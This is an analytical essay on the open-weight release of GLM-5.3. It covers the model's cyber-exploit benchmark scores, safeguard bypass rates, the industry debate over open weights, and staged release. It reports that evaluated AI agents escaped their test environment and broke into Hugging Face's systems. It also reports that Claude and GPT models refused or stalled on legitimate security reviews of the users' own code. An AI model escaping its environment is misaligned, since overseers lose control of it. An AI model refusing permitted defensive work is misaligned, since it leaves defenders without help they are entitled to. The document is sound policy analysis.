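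Z.ai built GLM-5.3 by further training the base model it had used for GLM-5.2. Some of that training rewarded the model for finding security flaws, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), from the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai hadn't intended such a large gain in exploiting them. Z.ai wrote in its model card that cyber capability had developed faster than it expected. GLM-5.3 is about the same size as GLM-5.2 and needs about the same hardware, so no one could have predicted the gain from either.

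The table gives scores on ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the share of 16 levels of success it reaches, averaged over all the flaws.

| Model | Who can use it | Score | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
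| GLM-5.2 | Anyone | 24.4% | Z.ai (CAISI measured 21.4%) |
| Kimi K3 | Anyone | 32.2% | Z.ai |
| Claude Opus 4.8, classifiers off | The public gets it with classifiers on | 38.1% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Anyone, once the weights are out | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| Claude Mythos Preview, classifiers off | Chosen defenders | 57.2% | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Vetted organisations | 78.0% | Z.ai |

These scores allow a numerical estimate of marginal risk, though a test score is only a rough stand-in for uplift. GLM-5.3 adds no risk compared with Mythos 5, but the public can't use Mythos 5. Kimi K3 was the best existing open-weight model on this test, at 32.2%. Fable 5 gives the public roughly the hacking ability of Opus 4.8, which scored 38.1%. Publishing GLM-5.3 therefore added about 16 points over the higher of these scores. This estimate assumes that the closed models' safeguards hold, and it combines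 scores from two testers whose results for GLM-5.2 differ by three points.

Z.ai said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and had systems that screened risky requests and monitored the model's work. It said only verified users would get the most sensitive cybersecurity functions. Of these protections, only the trained refusals are part of the weights. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai acknowledged that once the weights were public, it couldn't control how people modified or used the model.

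*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, while it was still delaying the release of the main model's weights. Flash has 320 billion weights and a licence that places no restrictions on use.

### What the tests found afterwards

CAISI's assessment, published on 17 September, found that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Twelve days later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported tests by Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. The difference is small enough to be chance, so the two were about equal on this test. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to chosen defenders, who had a head start of about five months and used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in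 critical software.

The team also tried simple techniques for getting past GLM-5.3's safeguards, which worked between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. This shows how little effort it takes to misuse GLM-5.3, but it matters less for the decision to publish than it may seem, because a skilled team could have trained the refusals away even if the bypass rate had been zero. The protected Claude models also have classifiers, which GLM-5.3 doesn't have when someone runs it alone.

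Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains customers if businesses think open-weight models are unsafe, while Z.ai wants to sell GLM-5.3. Both companies therefore have reason to rate the model's abilities highly, so public bodies are a better check. Besides CAISI, Japan's AI Safety Institute published an assessment on 30 October. It found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), which agrees with Z.ai's own figures.

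The security firm Irregular tested the published weights of GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, each with several stages that depended on one another. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that it still trails the leading models. In a separate test of finding flaws planted in open-source code, Irregular found that code the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it examined. High scores for finding flaws may therefore partly reflect memory, which is a reason for caution about Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.3 slightly beat Mythos 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws.

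Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu, égale presque Claude* (2026), a machine-written French summary of an article in The Decoder, also covers Anthropic's findings. It adds that GLM-5.3 Flash built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40, and that people were already sharing unlocked copies of GLM-5.3 online. The source is weak, but one would expect unlocked copies within weeks of such a release.

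### Whether attacks have followed

Nathan Lambert replied on 6 October that serious attacks had not appeared. This is a fair point against Anthropic's warning, since one might expect to see some harm if unguarded capability were a good guide to it. But less than six weeks had passed since Z.ai's earliest planned date for publishing the full weights. Criminals need time to build tools around a model, and companies may discover a break-in only months later. The simulation by Clymer and colleagues had a similar lag of about three months.

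Reports from before the release are mixed. In June, hackers were discussing how to jailbreak GLM-5.2, but the AI-made exploits researchers had seen in real attacks were still poor, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

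The evidence published since Lambert's reply, from Irregular and from Japan's institute, measures what GLM-5.3 can do, not what criminals have done with it. Lambert's argument will be much stronger if a year goes by without serious attacks. That would suggest that hackers are limited by something other than capability, such as the need to find victims or launder money, and that the rule of unguarded capability is too strict for cybersecurity. A year without attacks would be much weaker evidence about biology, where a single success could be catastrophic.

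### The industry letter and Amodei's answer

In July 2026, technology companies signed an open letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. Its best-known backer was Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the launch of Kimi K3 prompted the campaign, and that Google and OpenAI signed after initially abstaining. The signatories argued that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition, give customers more control and make safeguards easier to develop. They also argued that broad access helps defenders more than attackers.

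The letter praises customers' control, which is the host's power to decide which programs run. That power also lets a malicious user leave out the filter. The signatories' argument for safety depends on defenders making better use of the models than attackers do, and doesn't require filters to work on released models.

Their claim about safeguards is partly right. Thinking Machines points out that researchers needed open weights to learn how shallow refusal training is, including that much of it affects only the first few tokens of an answer. Such research can help developers improve refusal training and the classifiers that hosts run, but it can't restrain someone who runs the model without the classifier.

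In Anthropic's statement of 27 July, Amodei wrote that he had never supported a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous abilities a public good. He would not sign the letter. He relies on the premise that whoever runs the weights controls what runs alongside them. He wrote that it is very difficult to apply guardrails to open models or monitor their use, and that nobody can withdraw the weights after release. He thinks banning US businesses from using open models would not address the danger, because legitimate US businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks.

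To address misuse, Amodei mainly proposes requiring every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Weaker models would be exempt. He thinks test results should be used to determine whether open models pose more risk, and he says protections might be built into the weights, such as the removable modules that AE Studio and Anthropic have studied. Testing would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might agree to some of it because a pandemic would threaten China too.

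A law of this kind would have to specify how testers treat safeguards. If they left every model's safeguards on, an open-weight model with a good filter could pass, and a malicious user could remove the filter on the day of release. If they turned all safeguards off, Claude Fable 5 would get the same result as Mythos 5, although the public can use only Fable 5, the protected version. Under the rule of unguarded capability, testers would test a hosted model with its safeguards on and check how well the developer protects its weights. They would test an open-weight model after removing every safeguard that a capable user could remove.

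Such a law would be harder on companies that publish weights, since a closed developer can meet the standard by adding classifiers. Axios reports that critics, including the White House AI adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. The signatories have interests too, so the arguments have to be judged without assuming good faith on either side. Nvidia, for instance, sells the chips on which people run open models, so those models bring it more customers.

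Neither side has yet shown whether broad access favors defenders. Amodei doubts it most for biology, where he thinks a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. OpenAI, which had signed the letter, sounded less confident after GLM-5.3 appeared. On 17 August its president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with near-leading hacking skills would probably speed up the threat significantly. A company can oppose a ban and still worry about a particular release, but his warning fits poorly with the claim that broad access mainly helps defenders.

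### Defenders who want a model without a filter

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face investigated, the guardrails on leading US models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, instead.

Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, describes a similar experience in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026). His team asked Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to review the security of OpenWorker, the team's own open-source AI agent. One model stopped early, and in the other case the service tried to hand the task to a less capable model. The team finished the review with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Ng writes that he can't think of any security benefit in refusing to help people find flaws in their own code, and that security officers at other companies have the same complaint.

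OpenWorker's code is public, so an attacker could submit it with the same request as Ng and get the same list of flaws. The host usually can't tell who is asking, so a classifier that allowed Ng's request would also allow the attacker's unless the host checked identities.

These defenders rely on two premises about filters. The first is that the host decides which programs run, which matters because defenders who use an open model become the host. The second is that classifiers can't reliably distinguish defence from attack. The case for unfiltered models would be weaker if classifiers could, or if every defender could get quick approval. Anthropic and Z.ai both have approval schemes for security work, but a company under attack can't wait days for an answer. It could apply in advance, though many small organisations won't think to do so.

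Both stories support keeping models like GLM-5.2 available, because these models were good enough for the job, and neither shows that defenders needed something stronger. They also suggest that hosts should relax their filters for tasks that open-weight models can already do. Refusing such a task delays a defender, while an attacker can get the same help by running GLM-5.2. Anthropic partly does this, since Fable 5 passes flagged requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. But Opus 4.8 scored well below GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, so Fable 5's filter also withholds abilities that attackers can now get from a public model.

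### Staged release

A developer can widen access to a model step by step before it publishes the weights, which keeps its classifiers and monitoring in place for a time. OpenAI did something like this in 2019, when it first withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model and published smaller versions over several months. The stages that Thinking Machines describes differ in how much control the developer keeps:

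| Stage | What the developer can still do | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access for chosen defenders | Filter, keep records, ban users and withdraw the model | Defenders find and fix weaknesses early |
| Hosted retraining, where customers adapt the model on the developer's machines | The same, although customers can change how the model behaves | Defenders can build their own tools |
| Access to the weights for vetted researchers | Choose the researchers and control the conditions | Researchers learn how well the safeguards work |
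| Hosted access for the public | Filter, keep records, ban users and withdraw the model | The developer sees some of the ways people try to misuse the model |
| Published weights | Publish a better version, but not recall this one | Anyone can run, study and adapt the model |

Hosted retraining is the closest option to open release that still leaves the provider in control of the weights. Customers can train the model on their own data, which covers much of what they want from open weights. It also makes misuse easier than ordinary hosted access, since a customer can try to train away the model's refusals. But the provider can monitor the training, keep its filters running and close the account. Thinking Machines sells such a service, called Tinker, so it has a commercial reason to recommend this stage. Giving researchers the weights risks a leak, as happened with LLaMA.

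How much a delay achieves depends on how fast defenders work. In the earlier example based on Commey's formula, defenders needed six months on average and attackers needed two years to find another route to the capability. A two-week delay, like Z.ai's, gives those defenders a 7% chance of finishing first. If they needed one month on average, their chance would be 37%. Two weeks is enough to fix some of the worst flaws in a few important programs, but not to prepare every hospital and town council. Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, and it began a programme to scan open-source projects, which should help secure the software those organisations use.

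Misuse during the hosted stages is also a poor guide to misuse after the weights are released. A careful attacker who knows the release is two weeks away can wait, because using the hosted version would leave a record. The developer might then see little abuse and wrongly conclude that few people want to misuse the model. Testing an unlocked version, as Thinking Machines and OpenAI did, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on attackers using the hosted version.

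Z.ai announced a likely release date along with the model, while Thinking Machines wants each step of a release to depend on the results of the last one. Under its scheme, a developer may stop at any stage and reconsider when defences have improved. Tse and colleagues favour deciding late because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can't take them back. OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before using the models that are best at hacking. Z.ai could require the same of customers of its own service, but anyone who has the GLM-5.3 weights can use the model without registering.
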